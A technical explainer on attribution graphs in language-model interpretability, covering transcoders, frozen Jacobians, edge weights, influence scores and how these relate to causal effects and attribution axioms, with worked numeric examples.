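# Attribution graphs as local linear explanations and their causal status

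## What an attribution graph shows

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the possible outputs, and internal signals in between, many of which people can describe in a few words ("the word Digital", "about to name a sport"). Each arrow is labeled with the amount that one node added to another. The graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the current method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues then released an open-source version, *circuit-tracer* (2025), that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

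An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this kind of explanation from the search for circuits (connected groups of components) that account for a capability across a dataset of prompts.

### The transformer in brief

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that goes by the name of its embedding. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving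 out normalization, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the two terms in the sum are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$.

Attention moves information between positions. For every position, each attention head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it (the attention pattern). It then transforms the vectors at those positions with a fixed matrix and adds them in proportion to the weights. Attribution graphs depend on this second step being linear once the weights are fixed, even though computing the weights is nonlinear.

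The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the inputs of several thousand neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get a vector of the original size. Normalization steps along the way divide the vector by a measure of its size. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

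### Features and transcoders

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for a diagram of the model's computation. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to mixed concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Researchers now mostly work instead with features, which are directions in the space of activations that are active on few inputs and often have a describable meaning. The standard tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time.

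A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the network at one place. Tracing a computation requires connecting features at different places, which is difficult when there is an MLP between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP and another feature just after it. The two are connected through a very large number of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection depends on the rest of the input. An experiment on one prompt might show that Polish surnames activated the later feature, but not whether English surnames can also activate it or whether Polish surnames fail to activate it on other prompts.

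Their solution was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. The link between two transcoder features at the same position has a fixed weight, which the earlier feature's activation scales on each prompt. Transcoder features seemed about as interpretable as autoencoder features. When the researchers rated 50 random features of each kind from one model, without knowing which were which, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

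Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same technique on GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They stressed that every direct link is exactly linear when transcoders are in place and attention scores are fixed, whereas earlier methods had to approximate the MLP.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, with one per layer, produced a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. *ADAG* (2026) builds its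 graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

Each claim about an attribution graph is about a particular model, and readers can easily lose track of which one. The original model is the language model that people use and want explained.

The full replacement model is the original with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction, while attention runs as usual. It accepts any prompt but only roughly matches the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two models had the same most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. Small errors at one layer carry into the next and compound.

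An attribution graph describes a local replacement model, which is built separately for each prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record every attention pattern and every normalization denominator (the number by which a normalization step divides). They then rebuild the computation with transcoder features, holding the recorded values fixed. Finally, at each layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant.

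| | Original model | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | as trained | transcoder features | transcoder features plus constant error terms |
| Attention patterns | computed on each run | computed on each run | fixed at recorded values |
| Normalization denominators | computed on each run | computed on each run | fixed at recorded values |
| Prompts | any | any | one |
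| Match with the original's output | – | same top token on about half of test prompts (18-layer model) | exact on its own prompt |

The exact match in the last column doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms are constants that make up whatever it missed. A bad transcoder would match just as exactly, with larger error terms. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that the error terms are specific to the given input, so the exact match holds only for that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The replacement model may respond to a change differently from the original model, and may even reach the same output by different steps.

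The rebuilt model keeps one nonlinearity, which is that a feature outputs zero unless its summed input, the preactivation, exceeds a threshold. One feature's direct influence on another's preactivation is linear, but Ge and colleagues note that influence along a longer path may not be, because a feature in the middle of the path can switch off. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the method slightly differently. It counts the features' own nonlinearities among the frozen parts, and so calls the whole model linear around the given input.

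### Nodes, edges and omissions

The graph has four types of node:

- Token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt.
- Active features. A feature that is active at two positions gives two nodes.
- Error nodes, which stand for the constants that make up for the transcoder's mistakes.
- Output nodes, which are the logits of likely next tokens. The open-source library takes the ten most likely, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

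In an attribution graph, edges run from token, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. No edges run into error nodes, so a path traced back from an output ends when it reaches one. On some prompts, this leaves the model's behavior unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

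Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attended to a particular token, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly includes edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Inactive features are absent by default, even when the output depended on their being inactive.

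The raw graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and, by the researchers' own measure, reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand into supernodes.

### Reading one graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model is probably not reproducing an abbreviation from its training data.

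The graph is easiest to read backwards from the output. A "say DAG" feature has a positive edge to the "DAG" logit. Features that promote a letter in a particular place, with labels such as "say \_A" and "say DA\_", feed into the "say DAG" feature. The paths begin at features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one box.

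The edges from words to letters connect different positions in the text, so they pass through attention heads. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output, which represents the part of its contribution that arrives through attention without passing through another feature. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also add to the output.

In the graph, "National" contributes almost nothing to the answer. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend. If they are right, it matters to the answer in a way the graph cannot show. A small number on an edge means that little influence passed along the pathways the method follows.

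### Contribution and causal effect

The numbers on the edges of an attribution graph are contributions. A contribution is the part of a value that came from a given source, such as the part of the input to "say DAG" on this prompt that came from "say DA\_". People who read attribution graphs usually want causal effects, because they want to know what the model's answer depended on. A causal effect is the difference between a value as it is and as it would be if the source were different. The remaining questions are what exactly the contributions measure and when they predict what would happen if something inside the model changed.

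A source's contribution to a feature can differ from the effect of removing that source, even in simple cases. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 5 receives 6 from source A and 4 from source B. Its preactivation is 10, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 10. Removing B would lower the activation to 6, a drop of 4, equal to B's contribution. Removing A would lower the preactivation to 4, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop by 10 to 0, though A contributed only 6.

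One can measure a feature's causal effect in a neural network with an intervention, which means running the same prompt again, setting an internal activation to a chosen value, and letting the rest of the model run from there. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's signal by setting it to zero or to an average. The counterfactual is the situation that the altered run represents, such as the feature being absent, being weaker, or having the value it takes on another prompt. The measured effect of the same feature can differ between counterfactuals, so a causal effect is always relative to a particular one.

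For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues set the features in a group to the negative of their observed values and kept attention patterns fixed. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA\_" became less active when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the edges suggest. They report results for the layer range where each suppression hurt the output most, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

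Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of its "Texas" features by −4 and raised its "California" features to ten times their usual value. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

Interventions also show the difference between a direct effect, which a single edge represents, and a total effect, which includes everything that follows from the change. Hanna and Ameisen studied how models in the Qwen-3 family continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant", and in the larger models, features for "accountant" are active before the model produces the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts of this type. When the researchers repeated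 the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, the effects were much weaker, because much of the influence had gone through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". Someone who looked only at the edge from "accountant" to the output would have underestimated the effect of removing the feature.

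## What an edge weight states exactly

An edge weight is the amount that one node adds to another node's preactivation without passing through any other node of the graph. For an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on the prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of activation adds to the target's preactivation.

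### The edge formula

Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder vector is what an active feature adds to the residual stream. The weight connects the source's decoder vector $d_s$ to the target's encoder vector $e_t$ in three steps:

1. The source adds the vector $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream at its own layer and position.
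2. The residual stream and the attention heads carry this vector to the target's layer and position. With attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, every operation along the way is linear, so one matrix $J_{s \to t}$ can stand for all of them together. The vector arrives as $a_s J_{s \to t} d_s$.
3. The target takes the dot product of what arrives with its encoder vector.

The result is

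$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ is the frozen Jacobian. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, and "frozen" means that the nonlinear parts of the model are treated as constants. A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its edge weight sums one such product for each layer from the source's own to the last before the target's.

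Suppose that $d_s = (1, 1)$ and $e_t = (1, 0.5)$, and that $d_s$ stays unchanged in the residual stream until the target reads it. The frozen Jacobian is then the identity matrix, and the weight before multiplying by the source's activation is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If the source's activation is 2, the edge weight is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$.

For an edge that starts at a token embedding or an error node, the embedding or error vector replaces $a_s d_s$. For an edge that ends at an output logit, the vector the model uses to compute that logit replaces $e_t$. The target can be any direction in the residual stream. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used the direction of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations. Their graphs trace why the concept was detectable on a prompt, whether or not the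 model went on to express it.

The weights can mislead when they aren't multiplied by the source feature's activation, because a dot product exists for every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled features from the 18-layer model and checked which pairs were ever active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Multiplying by the activation removes these connections from the graph of any prompt where the source feature is inactive.

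### The paths inside an edge

A vector can travel from source to target by many routes. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream or moves through one attention head, possibly to a later position. Ameisen and colleagues expand the frozen Jacobian as a sum over all of these routes:

$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} \pi_{p,n} \cdots \pi_{p,2}\, \pi_{p,1}$$

Here $p$ is a path of $n$ steps, one for each layer between source and target. A step that stays in the residual stream is the identity matrix. A step through a head is the head's fixed matrix multiplied by the attention weight between the two positions on this prompt. The formula leaves the recorded normalization factors implicit.

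If the source and target are at different positions, every path between them includes at least one attention head. For example, two heads could connect the same two features as before, with the source now at an earlier position. One head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.4 and turns $d_s$ into $(2, -1)$, so it contributes $2 \times 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. The other gives it a weight of 0.3 and turns $d_s$ into $(-2, 0)$, so it contributes $2 \times 0.3 \times (-2) = -1.2$. The graph shows only the total, which is zero, even though both heads moved information from the source to the target.

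The sum includes only paths that bypass the MLPs. A source's effect through an MLP appears in the graph as a chain of edges through transcoder features. *ADAG*, which uses raw neurons as nodes, also blocks the gradient through the MLPs between two neurons when it computes their edge.

Edge weights can be computed without listing the paths. A single backward pass, which computes derivatives from an output back towards the inputs, gives the target's gradient at every earlier layer and position. Hanna and Ameisen describe the remaining step as multiplying this gradient by each source's output vector. One backward pass therefore yields all the edges into one target, and the computation needed for a full graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

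### The constant in the sum

Since everything between the nodes is linear, the contributions to a target add up. Ameisen and colleagues write that a feature's preactivation is simply the sum of its incoming edges, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* has a similar formula. Both leave out a constant. The full identity is

$$h_t = b_t^{\text{eff}} + \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the preactivation and the sum runs over all token, feature and error nodes with an edge to $t$.

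*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) derives the constant in full for FLUX.1, a family of image-generating transformers, and calls it the effective bias. It contains the target's own encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, the biases inside the attention heads, the fixed shifts that follow normalization, and small corrections for rounding. Most of these terms enter the model before the target and reach it through the same frozen operations as everything else. The attention patterns and normalization denominators in those operations change with the prompt, so the effective bias is constant only for a given prompt.

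Mazur and colleagues note that one could assign the decoder biases to the error nodes instead, and the sum would still be exact. They keep the biases separate so that an error node contains only what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The identity holds for the complete graph, which researchers rarely use. Mazur and colleagues checked the sum for 86 target features in FLUX.1 [schnell] after discarding edges weaker than 0.001. The sum of the remaining edges differed from the preactivation minus the constant by a median of 6.5% for features at image positions and 4.2% for those at text positions, mostly because so many tiny edges had been removed. Pruning raised the medians to 10.9% and 8.3%.

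An exact sum may also consist largely of terms that nobody can interpret. In the pruned graphs for text positions, features supplied 84% of the total on average and error nodes 3.5%. For image positions, features supplied 46% and error nodes 30%. The image graphs therefore explain about half as much, although their sums are equally exact.

### What freezing removes from the derivative

A true Jacobian describes how a function's output responds to a small change in its input. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this description holds only near the point where the Jacobian is computed. One could compute an edge weight by multiplying the original model's true Jacobian by the source's activation. This is an older attribution method called gradient times activation, and it gives different numbers because the true Jacobian includes derivatives that the frozen Jacobian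 omits.

Some of the difference is only in how effects are recorded. The original model's gradient runs through the neurons of every MLP on the way, the input-dependent route that Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to avoid. In an attribution graph, transcoder features replace this route and appear as separate nodes. Only the error term, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder misses, has no such replacement. It would change with the MLP's input in the original model but stays fixed in the local replacement model.

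With attention, freezing removes something that no other node supplies. A head's output is a weighted sum $\sum_j p_j v_j$, where $p_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that the head takes from there. A small change in the input changes the output by

$$\sum_j p_j \, \delta v_j + \sum_j \delta p_j \, v_j$$

Freezing the pattern keeps the first sum and drops the second, so it attributes the whole effect of a product to one of its factors. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), a study of numerical errors in training, gives the derivatives for the parts of a head that compute the pattern. Each contains the factor $p_j(a_j - \mu_a)$, where $a_j$ is the effect the vector from position $j$ would have on the target quantity, and $\mu_a$ is the average of $a_j$ weighted by the attention $p_j$. If all the attended positions would have the same effect, this factor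 is zero and freezing the pattern loses nothing. The loss can be large when their effects would be very different, which is when a reader would most want to know why the head attends to some positions more than others.

Normalization also has a derivative that freezing drops. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the full Jacobian of the usual normalization step as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{y y^{\top}}{H} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}}{H}\right)$$

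where $\sigma$ is the denominator, $y$ the normalized vector, $H$ its length in entries and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. The last term comes from subtracting the mean, which is linear, so it survives. The term with $y y^{\top}$ comes from the denominator's response to the input, and freezing removes it.

For example, suppose source P adds 3 to the first entry of a two-number vector and source Q adds 4 to the second. Normalization, simplified here, divides the vector by its geometric length, 5. The target's input is the first entry of the result, 0.6.

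| | Source P | Source Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Jacobian times activation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| True Jacobian times activation | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Drop in the target on removing the source | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The frozen contributions add up to the target's value. The contributions from the true Jacobian add up to zero, because doubling both sources would leave the normalized vector unchanged. But the frozen version assigns Q a contribution of zero, even though removing Q would raise the target from 0.6 to 1.

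Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found this problem before attribution graphs existed. They wanted contributions that sum to the model's output, a property called completeness or conservation, and showed that gradient times input violates it in attention heads and in normalization. To restore it, they treated attention weights and normalization denominators as constants when computing the gradient, as attribution graphs also do.

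*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) compared the two kinds of Jacobian on whole language models. Golden froze attention patterns, denominators and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function, without using transcoders. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the frozen Jacobian times the input embeddings reproduced the final output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce them. Golden adds that the frozen Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input it was computed for.

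Ameisen and colleagues are therefore somewhat generous in comparing the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value of a function and its slope, so its error shrinks faster than the change in input. A frozen model matches the value but in general not the slope. In the example above, when P's contribution rises by 10%, the predicted increase in the target from the frozen Jacobian is 0.06, but the actual increase is 0.036. For a 1% rise, the figures are 0.006 and 0.0038, so the relative error is barely smaller.

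### How far an edge predicts correctly

The local replacement model freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators. Within it, an edge weight gives exactly how much the target's preactivation changes when the source changes and all other features stay fixed. The target's activation changes with its preactivation only while the target stays above its threshold.

In this example, a target has a threshold of 1, a constant of 0.2 and two sources. Source X has activation 2 and weight 1.5, so its edge is 3. Source Y has activation 1 and weight −0.5, so its edge is −0.5. The preactivation is $3 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7$, which is also the activation. The table shows the effect of lowering X while Y stays fixed.

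| Activation of X | Preactivation | Activation of the target | Actual change | Change expected from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −2.7 | −3 |

Halving X has exactly the expected effect. Removing X switches the target off, and the target can't lose more than its activation of 2.7. The error is largest between these two cases, just after the target crosses its threshold, where its activation drops abruptly from about 1 to 0 and the edge underestimates the loss by 0.9. In general, the prediction is right for any combination of changes that lowers the preactivation by less than its distance to the threshold, here 1.7. Increases have no such limit, so removing Y raises the target by 0.5, as Y's edge implies.

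This is why the definition uses the target's preactivation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the derivative of the target's activation instead. The two versions agree when the target is active and its activation equals its preactivation. When the target is inactive, the derivative of its activation is zero, so every edge is zero, but edges to the preactivation still show what is keeping the feature inactive. Mazur and colleagues chose the preactivation partly for this reason.

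The range shrinks once other features are free to respond. Changing X may also change features between X and the target, which pass the change on along longer paths. The forecast then holds only if none of these features switches on or off, a condition that Mazur and colleagues state explicitly. The more features a change reaches, the more likely it is that one of them crosses its threshold. Readers can't see this risk in the graph, because edge weights don't include the distance to the threshold and inactive features are usually absent.

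### Signed paths and influence

If a change keeps the same features active, the total effect of a source on a target in the local replacement model is a sum over all paths from the source to the target. Each path contributes the source's activation times the product of the weights $w$ along it. These contributions can be positive or negative, so they can cancel.

When researchers prune a graph, they rank nodes by a different quantity, influence, which ignores signs. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight with its absolute value and then scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these scaled weights, then

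$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other. The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on.

A source can have substantial influence on a target but no net effect on it. Suppose source S activates two features, M and N, which have no other inputs and a threshold of zero. M adds 2 to a target, N subtracts 2, and a token embedding adds 4 directly, so the target's preactivation is 4. Removing S switches off M and N, which leaves the target at 4. The net effect of S is therefore zero, but its influence is 0.5, because M and N each supply a quarter of the target's gross input of 8. The token embedding also has an influence of 0.5, but removing it would reduce the target to 0.

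A high score for S is reasonable for deciding what belongs in the diagram, because S drives two mechanisms that happen to offset each other on this prompt, and suppressing M alone would lower the target by 2. But the score is useless for predicting what removing S would do.

Scaling the edges discards further information. A feature may get 2.6 of its preactivation from the constant and only 0.1 from its single incoming edge, but that edge still has a scaled weight of 1 because the constant isn't a node. Influence also has no units, so one can't compare it directly with the size of a measured effect. When Mazur and colleagues tested influence against ablations, they could only check whether the two were correlated.

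Taking absolute values also does not recover every effect lost to cancellation. The two heads that contributed +1.2 and −1.2 inside one edge canceled before the absolute value was taken, so their influence is also zero. Merging nodes can cause the same problem. Mazur and colleagues merge all the positions at which a feature is active into one node by adding up its edges, and they note that a feature that helps the target at one position and hurts it at another ends up with a small edge.

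### Tests that an edge passes by construction

Given a particular transcoder, the derivation establishes how the local replacement model computed each preactivation on its prompt. Any perturbation of that model is consistent with the graph by definition, so no experiment inside it could refute the derivation. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran their ablations in the original image model.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that if one suppresses a feature in the original model while keeping attention patterns fixed, its direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the edge, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The match is certain when the intervention extends exactly to the layer where the target reads its input. If a graph has a chain from feature A to B to C to an output token, the effect of A on B is therefore expected, and only the effects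 on C and the token test the graph.

Exact sums also don't determine which graph is correct, because two transcoders trained on the same model can divide the same preactivation among different features, with different error terms, and both sets of edges will add up exactly. Whether either set corresponds to steps in the original model depends on how that model behaves when its MLPs, attention patterns and normalization denominators can respond to changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the denominators is one reason their replacement model often got the direction of an effect roughly right but its size badly wrong.

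## Which attribution axioms the graph satisfies

Before attribution graphs existed, researchers attributed a network's output to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and asked what makes such an attribution correct. Experiments did little to settle this. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the scores may be wrong, or the model may be reacting oddly to an image unlike any in its training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore proposed axioms that they thought every attribution should satisfy, and looked for a method that satisfied them. The edges into a single node of an attribution graph satisfy these axioms, but longer paths satisfy only some of them.

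### The axioms and integrated gradients

Suppose a function $F$ takes $n$ inputs. An attribution explains its output at an input $x$ by comparison with a baseline $x'$, a second input that stands for the absence of a signal. It assigns a number $A_i$ to each input $i$. The axioms are:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output, $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one input and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, that input has a nonzero attribution. A companion axiom, dummy, requires an attribution of zero for any input that $F$ doesn't depend on.
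- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every possible input have the same attributions, however differently they compute it.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one input differs, its attribution has to equal the whole change.

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at is integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

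Integrated gradients averages the derivative of the network's function $F$ with respect to input $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in input $i$ from its baseline value. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Implementation invariance follows because the formula uses only derivatives of $F$, which are the same for any two networks that compute $F$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

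Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by observing that people assign blame by imagining the supposed cause absent. They use a black image for vision models and all-zero embeddings for text, though no actual text has all-zero embeddings. They recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, but warn that this isn't enough. An imperceptible change to a photograph can reduce a network's score for its subject to zero, and attributions that use the altered photograph as the baseline would partly reflect that change.

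### Completeness at one node and along a path

Within the local replacement model, a target's preactivation is a linear function of its sources' activations plus a constant. The derivative is therefore the same everywhere on the line from baseline to input, and averaging it along that line gives the same value. With a baseline at which every source is zero, the integrated gradient of source $s$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, which is the edge weight. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the same equality holds for the parts of a transformer that freezing makes linear.

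This also explains the constant in the sum of edges. It is the target's preactivation at the baseline, so completeness holds exactly:

$$\sum_s A_{s \to t} = h_t - b_t^{\text{eff}} = F(a) - F(0)$$

Sensitivity and implementation invariance hold too, since the edges depend only on the coefficients of a linear function.

An edge weight therefore has an implicit baseline of zero. Zero is a natural baseline for a transcoder feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but less natural for a token embedding or an error node, which are practically never zero. The choice of baseline can change which source looks more important. Suppose source P has activation 2 and weight 1.5, and source Q has activation 1 and weight 1, so their edges are 3 and 1. If P has an activation of 1.8 on almost every similar prompt and Q is usually inactive, then relative to those typical values P contributes 0.3 and Q contributes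 1. Arora and colleagues compute attributions both relative to zero and relative to a matched prompt (such as "The parent" for "The parents").

Completeness holds only for the preactivation. In the earlier example with edges of 3 and −0.5, setting both sources to zero switches the target off and lowers its activation by 2.7, but the edges add up to 2.5.

Constants cause a bigger problem along a path. Suppose a feature has one input $x$ with weight 1, a constant of −1 and a threshold of zero, and the output copies the feature. The output is 2 at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 0$. Multiplying along the path gives $x$ a contribution of 3, but the integrated gradient is 2, because the derivative is zero for the first third of the interval from 0 to 3. Listing the constant as a separate contribution of −1 makes the contributions sum to 2, but they no longer describe a comparison with the baseline, where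 the feature is off and its constant has no effect on the output. In a full graph, every active feature between the tokens and the output adds a discrepancy of this kind.

Graphs built from the model's own neurons have a further problem when the MLPs are gated, as most modern ones are. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two linear functions of the same input, one of them after a nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues show that with the nonlinearity frozen, the gradient times the input equals twice the neuron's activation, so a path's contribution doubles each time it passes through such an MLP. They restore completeness with the half rule, which divides the gradient by two at each multiplication.

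The half rule is suitable for dividing up a neuron's activation, but not for predicting how the activation responds to a small change. If a neuron computes $x \cdot x$, its activation at $x = 3$ is 9. The gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18, and the half rule reduces this to 9. But when $x$ rises to 3.1, the activation rises by 0.61. The full gradient predicts a rise of 0.6, while the halved gradient predicts only 0.3.

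Integrated gradients can also lose its properties when applied to units inside a network, because those units don't move in a straight line as the input does. Arora and colleagues note that the versions used for internal units need not satisfy the original axioms, and that the version behind EAP-IG, a popular adaptation, averages the gradient before multiplying it by the unit's total change. They are right. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a unit computes $y = x^2$ and the output is $y^2$. The output changes by 1, but the average gradient times the change in $y$ is 2/3, so completeness fails. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, nevertheless describes EAP-IG as satisfying completeness and sensitivity.

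The choice of axioms also doesn't predict which method works best. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients, using ten backward passes, with their own method, RelP, on a subject-verb agreement benchmark. RelP freezes nonlinearities, applies the half rule and needs only one pass. It did better in almost every setting, and with it about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behavior.

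### The completeness score

Circuit tracing also has a completeness score, which measures something else. Ameisen and colleagues use it to measure how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens, as opposed to error nodes. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output (1 for the output itself) and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of its gross input that comes from error nodes, the score is

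$$\frac{\sum_t I_t (1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

A companion measure, the replacement score, is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than to error nodes.

Suppose an output gets 80% of its gross input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from an error node. This graph fully satisfies the completeness axiom, but its completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8 = 0.67$ and its replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

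On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. Per-layer transcoders of the same total size had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37, because their paths are longer and have more chances to end at an error. Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes then count as errors. On an acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27 nodes.

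The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The interpretable features in such a circuit work only in combination with the uninterpretable error nodes.

Arora and colleagues use "completeness" in another sense, from research on circuits. There, it measures how much of the behavior remains after removing the circuit from the model, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

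### Sensitivity and inactive features

Sundararajan and colleagues show how gradients violate sensitivity with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. Take $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0. The output changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 1, because the derivative is 1 for the first half of the way and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

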